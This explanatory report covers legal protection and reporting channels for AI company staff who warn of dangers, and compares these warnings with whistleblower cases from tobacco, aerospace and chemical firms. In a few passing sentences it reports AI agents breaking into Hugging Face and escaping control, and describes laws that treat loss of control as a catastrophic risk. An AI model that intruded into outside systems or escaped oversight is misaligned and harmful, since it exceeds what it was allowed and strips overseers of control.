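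The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report describes a split between executives and rank-and-file researchers over how fast to develop AI. Marks had written that senior employees were more worried. These accounts can both be true, because an executive may fear extinction more than a new researcher does and still think the best protection is for Anthropic to develop advanced AI first. Under the five premises, greater concern is therefore a reason to continue.

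Some staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still use such a model to build the next one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also internal. Anthropic also said in its reply to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It added that it may slow down or hold back, but did not commit to either.

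## Legal protection and reporting channels for AI staff

The employees who told Axios in November that their companies could not safely release their strongest models had good reason to stay anonymous. Most American whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking to the authorities, and building a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Since January 2026, California has also protected some AI staff who report a danger even if no law has been broken. But the law covers few jobs and does not help anyone who goes to the press.

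### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's tests show that users can trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards its own staff consider easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a fitting charge after a disaster, but until then it is unclear whether the company has done anything illegal. An employee who took the results to a government agency could therefore lose their job and have no legal claim.

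LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at AI companies. The section protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company, but not workers who report a serious danger that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that most other states have the same limit, though New York does not. Federal government employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

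Regulators can't count on AI companies to report dangers. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American requirement for companies to disclose alarming AI behavior they discover in testing. Existing rules mostly apply after a data breach, harm to consumers or a loss that matters to investors, so until then an employee may be the government's only source of information.

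### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The law gives new whistleblower rights to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for knowledge of bioweapons clearly qualifies. An engineer who guards a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) probably qualifies too, since the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to injury or property damage. A pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was at Anthropic, probably does not qualify. The definition doesn't mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower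 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

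- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds apply to potential harm, so an employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. Nobody has reported $1 billion in damage from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but a covered employee could report a stronger agent if they had good reason to think it could cause that much. Many serious harms still fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred users to kill themselves, one at a time, that would not count as a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks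 after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her firing, concerns about child safety would rarely meet the law's definition.

A covered employee can also report that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Staff can therefore report some broken promises as violations. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, so an employee would now have little basis for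 reporting it for failing to keep them.

In either case, the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. They can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

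### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large companies must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and employees need only act in good faith to use it. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report. A rule like this might have helped before the *Challenger* launch, when a dispute about the O-rings never reached the people running the shuttle program. The rule can't guarantee anonymity in practice, because only a handful of people may know the result of a particular test, and it doesn't require directors to act on what they read.

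Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, but SB 53 does not require them to publish their internal reporting policies. Publishing them would let outsiders compare companies' policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reported in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full policy.

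Under SB 53, an employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons if the employee had never reported anything. Brown & Williamson said that it fired Jeffrey Wigand because he communicated badly. Under a similar rule, once Wigand had shown that his memo on coumarin probably contributed to his firing, the company would have had to prove by that standard that it would have fired him for poor communication anyway.

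A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Before deciding, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to violations of its transparency rules and do not cover retaliation.

SB 53 also forbids companies to make contracts that stop covered employees from filing these protected reports. This is a stronger protection than leaving a judge to void the contract later, since many people obey a contract without knowing it is unenforceable.

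### Three employees with the same worry

Suppose three people at a large AI company in California believe that its next model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, and that managers plan to release it anyway.

The first tests models for biological risks, and she sends her results to the attorney general. SB 53 protects her because assessing this kind of danger is her job and an engineered virus could easily kill more than 50 people. She doesn't need to name a law that the company has broken. Her case could still fail if the danger she reports isn't "specific". A test in which the model gave correct instructions would probably be specific enough, but a general belief that AI might kill everyone, such as Evan Hubinger expressed in September, might not be.

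The second is an engineer who maintains the computers that train the model. She has seen the same results, but her job doesn't involve managing risk, so SB 53 gives her no right to report a danger or use the anonymous channel. She can rely on section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for other employees, if she has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking a law. It would therefore help her to look for a violation, such as a public statement that misrepresents the tests or a step in the published framework that managers skipped. If the company has told the truth and followed its framework, California's whistleblower laws may not protect her. She could pass her concern to the first employee, but SB 53 would protect only the first employee's report.

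The third is a researcher who posts his warning on X. Neither California law protects a report to the general public, even if his job is to assess risks. The company could fire him, and it could sue him if he revealed confidential information. If he had written to the attorney general first, the company could not lawfully punish him for that letter, but it could argue that it had fired him for the post. Hubinger and Samuel Marks were in much the same position when they publicly agreed with Coxon, and they depended on Anthropic's tolerance.

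### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A current case shows how hard it can be to fit a safety warning into a law that protects reports of illegal conduct. Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, as an engineer in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He at first reported directly to Musk, which would make him a senior insider. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), says that from January 2025 he warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable instructions for making bombs or bioweapons. In July he proposed testing Grok more rigorously and training it to refuse requests for such instructions. By his account, his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, said that "AI safety is useless". Ba fired him on September 15, 2025, the week Kim had planned to present his concerns about Grok to the company's leaders.

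These are one side's allegations. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety.

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after the firing, so Kim is suing mainly under section 1102.5 and other general employment laws. His lawyers therefore have to present his warnings as reports of illegal conduct. They argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, citing laws on weapons and consumer protection, among others. xAI could answer that Kim was predicting what users might do with Grok rather than reporting a violation. SB 53 would have made the argument about bioweapons much simpler, but it might not have covered Kim. He led a team that built research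 tools, so he would have had to show that managing catastrophic risk was part of his job.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring 50 potential victims or a job in risk management. It also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. The second employee in the example could rely on this law. The third could not, because Bullock and Arnold explain that it would not protect disclosures to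 the media or watchdog groups. They add that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms either.

There are good reasons for these limits. A law that protected every disclosure could let a resentful employee give technical secrets to a competitor and claim it was a warning. Government agencies can receive confidential information without publishing it.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want it strengthened. One of them, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, which has proposed its own amendments. They point out that the bill would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for demanding one. The Securities and Exchange Commission already punishes companies for this in finance, and one of its cases ended in an $18 million penalty. They also want the bill to protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can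 cut off when they find something embarrassing, and to state that taking away an employee's equity is retaliation. The equity provision would need only one sentence and would directly address the threat that OpenAI once used against departing staff.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Also that June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals in late August.

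### The European reporting tool

The European Union opened its reporting channel before its protection against retaliation was due to begin. At the end of November 2025, the EU's AI Office launched a website where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox, so officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The tool is open to more people than SB 53's channel. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as people who can use it.

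The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, was due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the eight months before that, people had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* notes that some reports about privacy, consumer protection or product safety may already have been protected.

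The directive, like section 1102.5, protects reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so ignoring a catastrophic danger may be illegal in Europe. The directive can also protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent. That could help a researcher in Paris who posts a warning on X, but it would probably do little for a researcher fired in San Francisco.

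### Early use and the White House accord

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to be public. Staff may have made reports that nobody outside the government knows about, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports it has reviewed. The first count will be as hard to interpret as the rise in reports to Boeing's Speak Up channel, and a low count could also mean that the law covers few employees.

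In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the alert did not identify any company or investigation. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Employees will then be able to report violations of these requirements as well.

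The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might check, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

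Because the accord is voluntary, a company does not break the law by missing a deadline, and an employee who reports the failure may have no protection. That would change in California if a large company wrote the same promises into its published safety framework, because SB 53 would then require the company to keep them.

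## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Whistleblower laws steer warnings toward people with power over the company, on the theory that warnings to them are more likely to lead to change than warnings to managers. The company cases mostly support that theory. The table gives the time from each warning to the first change that can be dated and was at least partly in line with the warning, though the warning did not always cause the change. It leaves out Devin Kim's case against xAI because no court has yet tested his allegations.

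| Company and warner | Evidence behind the warning | Treatment of the person | Change made | Time to change | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris: Victor DeNoble, 1982 | Experiments on rats | Laboratory closed; bound to secrecy | Marketing limits, release of documents | 16 years | State lawsuits |
| Brown & Williamson: Jeffrey Wigand, 1992 | Federal draft report on coumarin | Fired, sued, investigated | Coumarin removed; later, marketing limits | Under 3½ years; 6 years | None known for coumarin; state lawsuits |
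| Morton Thiokol: Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, 1985–86 | Damaged seals, laboratory tests | Overruled, reassigned, reinstated | Booster joint redesigned | 3 years | Disaster, official inquiry |
| DuPont: Mack McFarland, 1988 | International review of ozone data | Listened to | Promise to stop making CFCs | 9 days | Treaty requiring a 50% cut |
| 3M: Kris Hansen and Rich Purdy, 1997–98 | Blood tests, estimate of harm to wildlife | Hansen taken off the research; Purdy persuaded to stay | End of PFOS production announced | 3 years | EPA pressure without a ban |
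| Boeing: MCAS engineers, 2015–16 | Design questions, a test flight | No known punishment | Software compares both sensors | 5 years | Two crashes, grounding |
| Boeing: Ed Pierson, 2018 | Factory data on delays and defects | Heard; no known punishment | Production capped | 5½ years | FAA, after a door plug blew out |
| Google: Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Survey of published studies | Removed | None that limited the models | None yet | None able to compel |
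| Meta: Arturo Béjar, 2021 | Survey of users | No reply from the chief executive | Teen Accounts | 3 years | State lawsuits |
| Google: Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Expert judgment | Thanked on leaving | None known | None yet | None |
| OpenAI: Jan Leike, 2024 | Experience of leading the safety team | Chief executive agreed; team dissolved | Outside assessors admitted | 2½ years | Voluntary accord, after agents escaped |
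| Anthropic: Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, 2026 | Expert judgment | No known punishment | Outside evaluators admitted | 5 weeks | None able to compel |

The response times depend heavily on the starting date. DuPont's nine days become 14 years if counted from the first scientific warning about CFCs.

Strong evidence did not bring quick action. DeNoble had controlled experiments, and his case took the longest. Hubinger and Marks offered only their judgment, and Anthropic admitted outside evaluators five weeks later. But this is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product, and Anthropic's chief executive had his own reasons for admitting them.

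### Four possible causes of change

Company documents reached outsiders in most of the cases where a product changed. Leaked papers helped the states sue the tobacco companies, Purdy copied his resignation letter to the EPA, and Meta's own research became evidence against it. A regulator or lawyer who has a company's own measurements no longer has to prove the hazard from scratch. DuPont fits this explanation worst because it gave up CFCs without any leak, but the decisive measurements were already public. Gebru's case also fits poorly because Google kept expanding its plans for language models after her paper came out, but the paper revealed no secrets. Documents seem to matter most when they show that a company knew something the public did not.

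Bodies with the power to compel the companies brought about the tobacco settlement, the cap on Boeing's production and the limits on Meta. 3M fits this pattern least well, since it stopped making PFOS although the EPA could not easily have banned it. Authorities also do not always use their legal power. The FAA could have refused to approve MCAS but apparently never saw Boeing's worst test result, and NASA could have postponed the *Challenger* launch but its managers resisted waiting. Legal power works best alongside documents, because an authority needs evidence as well as a willingness to act on it.

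Managers who accept that a danger exists can act on it more easily when they have an affordable alternative. This helps to explain why two companies withdrew whole product lines, since CFCs and PFOS each made up only a small part of their makers' sales. Cigarette companies had no comparable alternative. *Challenger* fits this explanation least well, because waiting for warmer weather would only have delayed the launch. Boeing's plane, too, already carried the second sensor that MCAS needed. In both cases, managers seem to have thought the danger small, so even a modest precaution looked unnecessary.

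The warner's rank explains the least about how companies responded, especially at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg never answered Béjar, a former head of user safety, but Instagram paused its version for children soon after a leak by Frances Haugen, who was not a senior insider. At 3M, a new employee's blood tests helped to end production two decades after one of the division's top scientists, by his own account, had failed to persuade executives.

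Rank may have more effect on how a company treats the person. Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing*, a study of 1,000 cases from a British advice line, concluded that senior staff ran a higher risk of dismissal. Among callers who described management's response to their first attempt to raise a concern, employers had dismissed 30% of managers and 12% of unskilled workers. They had dismissed 29% of executives and supported 43%, but those percentages fit a group of just seven people, so one more dismissal would have raised the rate by 14 points.

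The table can't show how much each cause contributed. The four causes, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only 12 rows, including two from Boeing and two from Google. A cause that looks decisive in one row usually appears alongside others.

### How often retaliation happens

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the largest recent collection of whole cases. It covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 definitely suffered retaliation and the evidence was unclear for another three, so the share is between 57% and 67%. Between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers, a range that also reflects missing information.

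Half of the 30 made their first report to someone outside the organization, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Several people in the table also reported inside their organization first and outside it later. Pierson, for example, warned the head of his program, then the chief executive, the board and finally Congress.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the message out. Only a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, and 43% of the organizations were government bodies. By comparison, companies clearly marginalized six of the 14 people named in the table. The table includes people like Hinton who left on good terms, which may explain why the share isn't higher even though marginalization is the broader term.

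Ordinary employees can fare much better. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, about 8% of whom said they experienced retaliation. Auditors are paid to find problems, so managers may be less likely to see their reports as disloyal. By contrast, in *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice*, the same British advice line, now called Protect, says 71% of the people who contacted it in 2025 reported victimization, bullying, suspension or dismissal. That figure is probably high partly because people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem have little reason to call.

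The choice of denominator matters as well. Public Concern at Work reported that employers dismissed 24% of people after they first raised a concern. But that is a share of the 297 callers who mentioned a response from management. Of all 868 who had raised a concern, the 71 people dismissed make up about 8%. (The true figure could be higher, since the advisers did not always hear what happened next.)

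Those who lose their posts can suffer serious financial harm. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, surveyed 92 people who had left their roles because they spoke out. Of those who gave details, 67% had a lower income from work afterward. The survey excluded anyone who had kept their role and found participants largely through advocacy groups, so it does not measure how common such harm is.

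Retaliation can also backfire. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) describes a 1999 study in which Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed or interviewed 293 American whistleblowers. Most had told a line manager and then senior management, each time expecting someone to correct the problem. Managers' attempts to discredit or punish them often turned a worried employee into a "persistent resister". Wigand fits that description, but Hansen does not, because she spent years repeating 3M's assurances after the company took her off the research. The study would rarely have included people like her, since its participants were all volunteers found through a whistleblower support group.

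Nearly all of this research relies on the employee's account. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of what follows a report and found that 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective. Companies usually give a reason other than the report for a dismissal, and these studies can rarely test whether it is true.

### Which reports are effective

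Near and Miceli set out the main theory in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995). They counted a report as effective if it helped to stop the wrongdoing, at least in part, within a reasonable time. They proposed that a report works better when it reaches someone powerful, inside or outside the organization, who supports the whistleblower. McFarland's experience at DuPont fits this well. But Near and Miceli were proposing a theory, and they complained that research to test it was "woefully absent".

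Later studies disagree about whether external reports work better than internal ones, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips explain. In 1998 Dworkin and Baucus found that external reports more often led to investigations and remedies, while internal ones usually failed, partly because people complained to the managers responsible. However, they studied 33 legal cases in which an employer had fired the whistleblower, and employees whose internal reports had worked would seldom appear in such a sample. In 2002 Miceli and Near compared internal and external reports in three studies of US federal employees and North American auditors, and found no significant difference in effectiveness.

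Vandekerckhove and Phillips followed the 868 people from the British advice line through up to four attempts to raise a concern. About 81% of the attempts were internal. Most often, nobody did anything in response. Only 16% of callers believed their first attempt had led to a serious investigation, compared with 25% for the second. Regulators seemed more effective than other outside bodies, especially when the person had already tried someone else.

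That result is moderate evidence that a body able to compel a company makes a difference. The evidence is no stronger because the researchers recorded what callers believed, some of the groups they compared were very small, and people with successful reports rarely need advice. They also could not identify callers who were mistaken, so a regulator that correctly dismissed a false alarm would have counted as ineffective.

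### Internal reports and later fines

Company hotlines provide far more data. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in fines and settlements. The researchers' earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), reported that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Greater hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

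The study makes it easier to believe Boeing when it calls a rise in reports a good sign. The researchers argue that every company has problems and that a busy hotline lets managers fix them early. But they found only an association between heavy hotline use and fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and among larger firms, those with weak governance used them less. The researchers controlled for related variables, but good management could still explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits.

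Few of the reports resemble the warnings in the table. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and 8% concerned workplace safety. None of the published categories covers products that might hurt the public. A hotline that handles harassment complaints well may not help a scientist who thinks the company's main product is dangerous.

### Why ignored warnings dominate the record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies ignore warnings, because ignored warnings are much more likely to become famous. Suppose companies receive 1,000 serious warnings, heed 800 and ignore 200. When a company heeds a warning, an engineer changes a part and there is usually nothing to report, so perhaps 1% of those cases, or 8, become public. Ignored warnings lead to resignations, lawsuits and accidents, so perhaps 30% of them, or 60, become public. Ignored warnings would then make up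 88% of the 68 public cases, but only 20% of all cases.

Someone who had read every public case could hardly tell whether companies ignore a fifth of warnings or half of them. If companies ignored 500 of the 1,000 warnings instead of 200, 150 ignored warnings and 5 heeded ones would become public, and the share of public cases in which the company ignored the warning would rise only from 88% to 97%.

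Selection also makes the people who give warnings look more reliable than they are. If *Challenger* had landed safely, few people outside the company would have heard of Boisjoly. When a company ignores a false alarm, no disaster follows, so there is no inquiry and usually no book. A similar selection effect probably explains part of the gap between the auditors' 8% rate of retaliation and the 57% to 67% among famous whistleblowers.

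### What the cases can still show

Strong evidence does not guarantee that a company will listen to a warning, as DeNoble's experiments show. Nor does the warner's seniority, as Wigand's dismissal shows. These two cases are enough to rule out a guarantee, even if companies quietly heeded many other warnings.

The cases also allow comparisons within one company. Selection affects which companies become well known, but it doesn't explain why the same company acted differently at different times. 3M made more PFOS after its early warnings and stopped once the EPA had the evidence too, and DuPont reversed its position on CFCs within three weeks. The comparisons are imperfect, since 3M's own evidence had also become stronger, but factors that stayed the same, such as the industry or the product, can't explain the changes.

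Sworn testimony and internal papers can also show where a warning stopped. Before the *Challenger* launch, the objection about the O-rings reached a NASA manager who chose not to pass it to his superiors. An organization can fix this problem by letting engineers take objections directly to whoever approves the launch, even if it doesn't know how often withheld warnings cause accidents.

To measure how often companies ignore warnings, researchers would need a list of warnings made before anyone knew how they would turn out. The hotline records that Stubben and Welch used come closest, since they include reports that never became news. But Stubben and Welch could not read what employees had written, so they could not tell which of the two million reports, if any, warned of a danger to the public.

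## What the record predicts for AI companies

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by writing down predictions before anyone knows the outcome. The five predictions in this table concern frontier AI companies through the end of 2028. They cover only warnings that become public, because the famous cases include few warnings that companies quietly heeded. The percentages are rough judgments, since a dozen cases are too few to calculate them from.

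| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings without documents, test results or a demonstration will mostly bring messaging | 80% | After a third or more of such warnings, the company changes a model or delays a release within six months |
| More safety staff will lose influence through reorganization than through dismissal | 85% | Companies fire more safety staff than they move out of dissolved or merged teams |
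| A company will delay its strongest model by three months or more only after an outside requirement or a visible accident | 80% | A company does so because of a staff warning alone |
| Leaders who agree with a warning will not bind their own company before its rivals | 75% | A company adopts alone a speed limit that it wants the law to impose on everyone |
| Outside assessors will get more access but no power to stop a release | 85% | A contract or law gives an assessor a veto |

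Events up to December 2026 can't confirm predictions made in that month, but they could already have contradicted one. None clearly has.

### Warnings without evidence

In most of the earlier cases where a product changed, outsiders had obtained the company's own documents. A general warning gives outsiders no comparable evidence, so the company can agree with it and continue as before.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test because so many people heard about it. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), counted 169 million views of Coxon's post within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. But Forlini (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026) objected that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and produced no emails or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. Dario Amodei said he agreed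 with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Five weeks later, Anthropic went beyond public statements and gave outside evaluators access, but it did not change or delay a model.

A much smaller complaint, made by Shane Jones at Microsoft, had a better outcome. In 2024 he warned that the company's AI image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, a claim that anyone with access to the generator could check. According to AIWI, Microsoft changed the product and Jones still works there.

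Someone who fears a future system may have no documents to show. Forlini also suggests that Coxon's lack of detail could make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would feel less pressure to prove everything. If so, some of them might eventually give more specific warnings.

### Reorganization and dismissal

A company doesn't have to give a reason for merging two teams, and an employee who keeps the same salary has little to sue over. OpenAI's record fits the prediction so far. At least five people in safety roles there are publicly known to have lost their jobs, but the company has dissolved three safety teams, and one of them, Mission Alignment, had more than five members.

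Outsiders can't always tell whether a safety team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. A team that still exists can also lose its influence. According to AIWI's summary of 16 anonymous cases, which it did not check with the companies, OpenAI cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and xAI had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025.

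This prediction is easy to satisfy because companies often reorganize for reasons unrelated to safety. Knowing whether anyone on the new team can still delay a release would be more informative.

### Costly change and outside checks

OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's suspension of internet access during its tests both followed accidents. Both companies have models stronger than the ones they sell. If either showed that it had held such a model back for three months because its staff objected, the third prediction would be wrong. Companies have good reason to publicize such restraint, so their silence is some evidence that it is rare.

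The fourth prediction is less certain. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favors voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. Anthropic could immediately adopt Amodei's proposed wait between models, but its competitors could use the time to catch up, so confidence in the prediction is still 75%.

A company gives up less by admitting assessors than by delaying a release. It loses some secrecy and staff time, but if assessors had a veto, it could lose a product launch. The published terms of the autumn's agreements don't let an assessor block a release.

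### How AI differs from the earlier industries

Unlike tobacco executives, who denied the danger of their products, several AI leaders speak openly about the danger of theirs. This makes retaliation for general warnings less likely, since firing someone for repeating what the chief executive says would be hard to justify. It also makes messaging easier, because a company can agree with a warning without committing to any change. Fortune notes that AI companies must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, before they sell shares to the public. Such disclosures are useful to regulators, but they also protect the company against investors who might later claim they weren't warned.

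However, open warnings may bring outside rules sooner. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that the subject got almost no attention in the White House or Congress. By September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing.

AI researchers are also scarce and often wealthy. Scarcity protects them from dismissal, and the third prediction could prove wrong if enough of them refused to work on a model. OpenAI's staff had that power in November 2023, though they used it to bring back Sam Altman. Wealth can free researchers to leave, but shares they haven't yet earned or can't yet sell give them a reason to stay quiet. Their bargaining power may not last, because companies will have less reason to fear losing researchers if they need fewer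 of them. Axios reported in February that OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself.

The worst harm from AI is still a prediction, so nobody can sue over it, and no state can demand that AI companies pay for treating victims, as Mississippi did with cigarette companies. This makes companies more likely to respond with messaging and slower to change. Smaller incidents provide some of the missing evidence. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security experts think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. But if companies make costly changes only after an accident, much depends on how bad the first serious one is. People had decades to respond to measured harm from cigarettes, and they might not have that long with AI.

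Rivals make it harder for a company to stop alone, which strengthens the fourth prediction. DuPont had rivals too, and a treaty solved the problem by binding them all. An AI treaty would be harder to get while governments want the technology for themselves. In Constantin (2026), *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, a Pentagon official dismisses Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The American military uses AI models, so the government is both a customer and the body best placed to impose limits, as NASA was before the *Challenger* launch.

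### The California report's tobacco lesson

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics for policy advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), used the history of tobacco to argue that governments should not leave companies in control of safety information.

By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. Companies lobbied against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and weak federal rules overrode tougher state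 ones.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should have to disclose what they know about their models' risks, because the companies know more about those risks than anyone else. Since a company can distort the evidence, they say independent experts should also check its claims, and the law should protect employees who reveal what it left out. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

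Their oil industry example may be a closer parallel to AI, because it also involved forecasts. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide in the air could rise 25% by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Independent experts could have examined those forecasts long before anyone could measure most of the harm.

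AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were. They publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and set their own limits, which is a good reason not to assume that they are hiding a known danger. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

The Internet Governance Project (2025), which reviewed the same draft, objected more broadly that planning for the distant effects of a new technology assumes knowledge that nobody has. It argued that regulators in 1975 could not have made today's internet secure. It also said most of the listed AI harms were familiar problems, such as malware and fraud, that are best handled by rules for each use.

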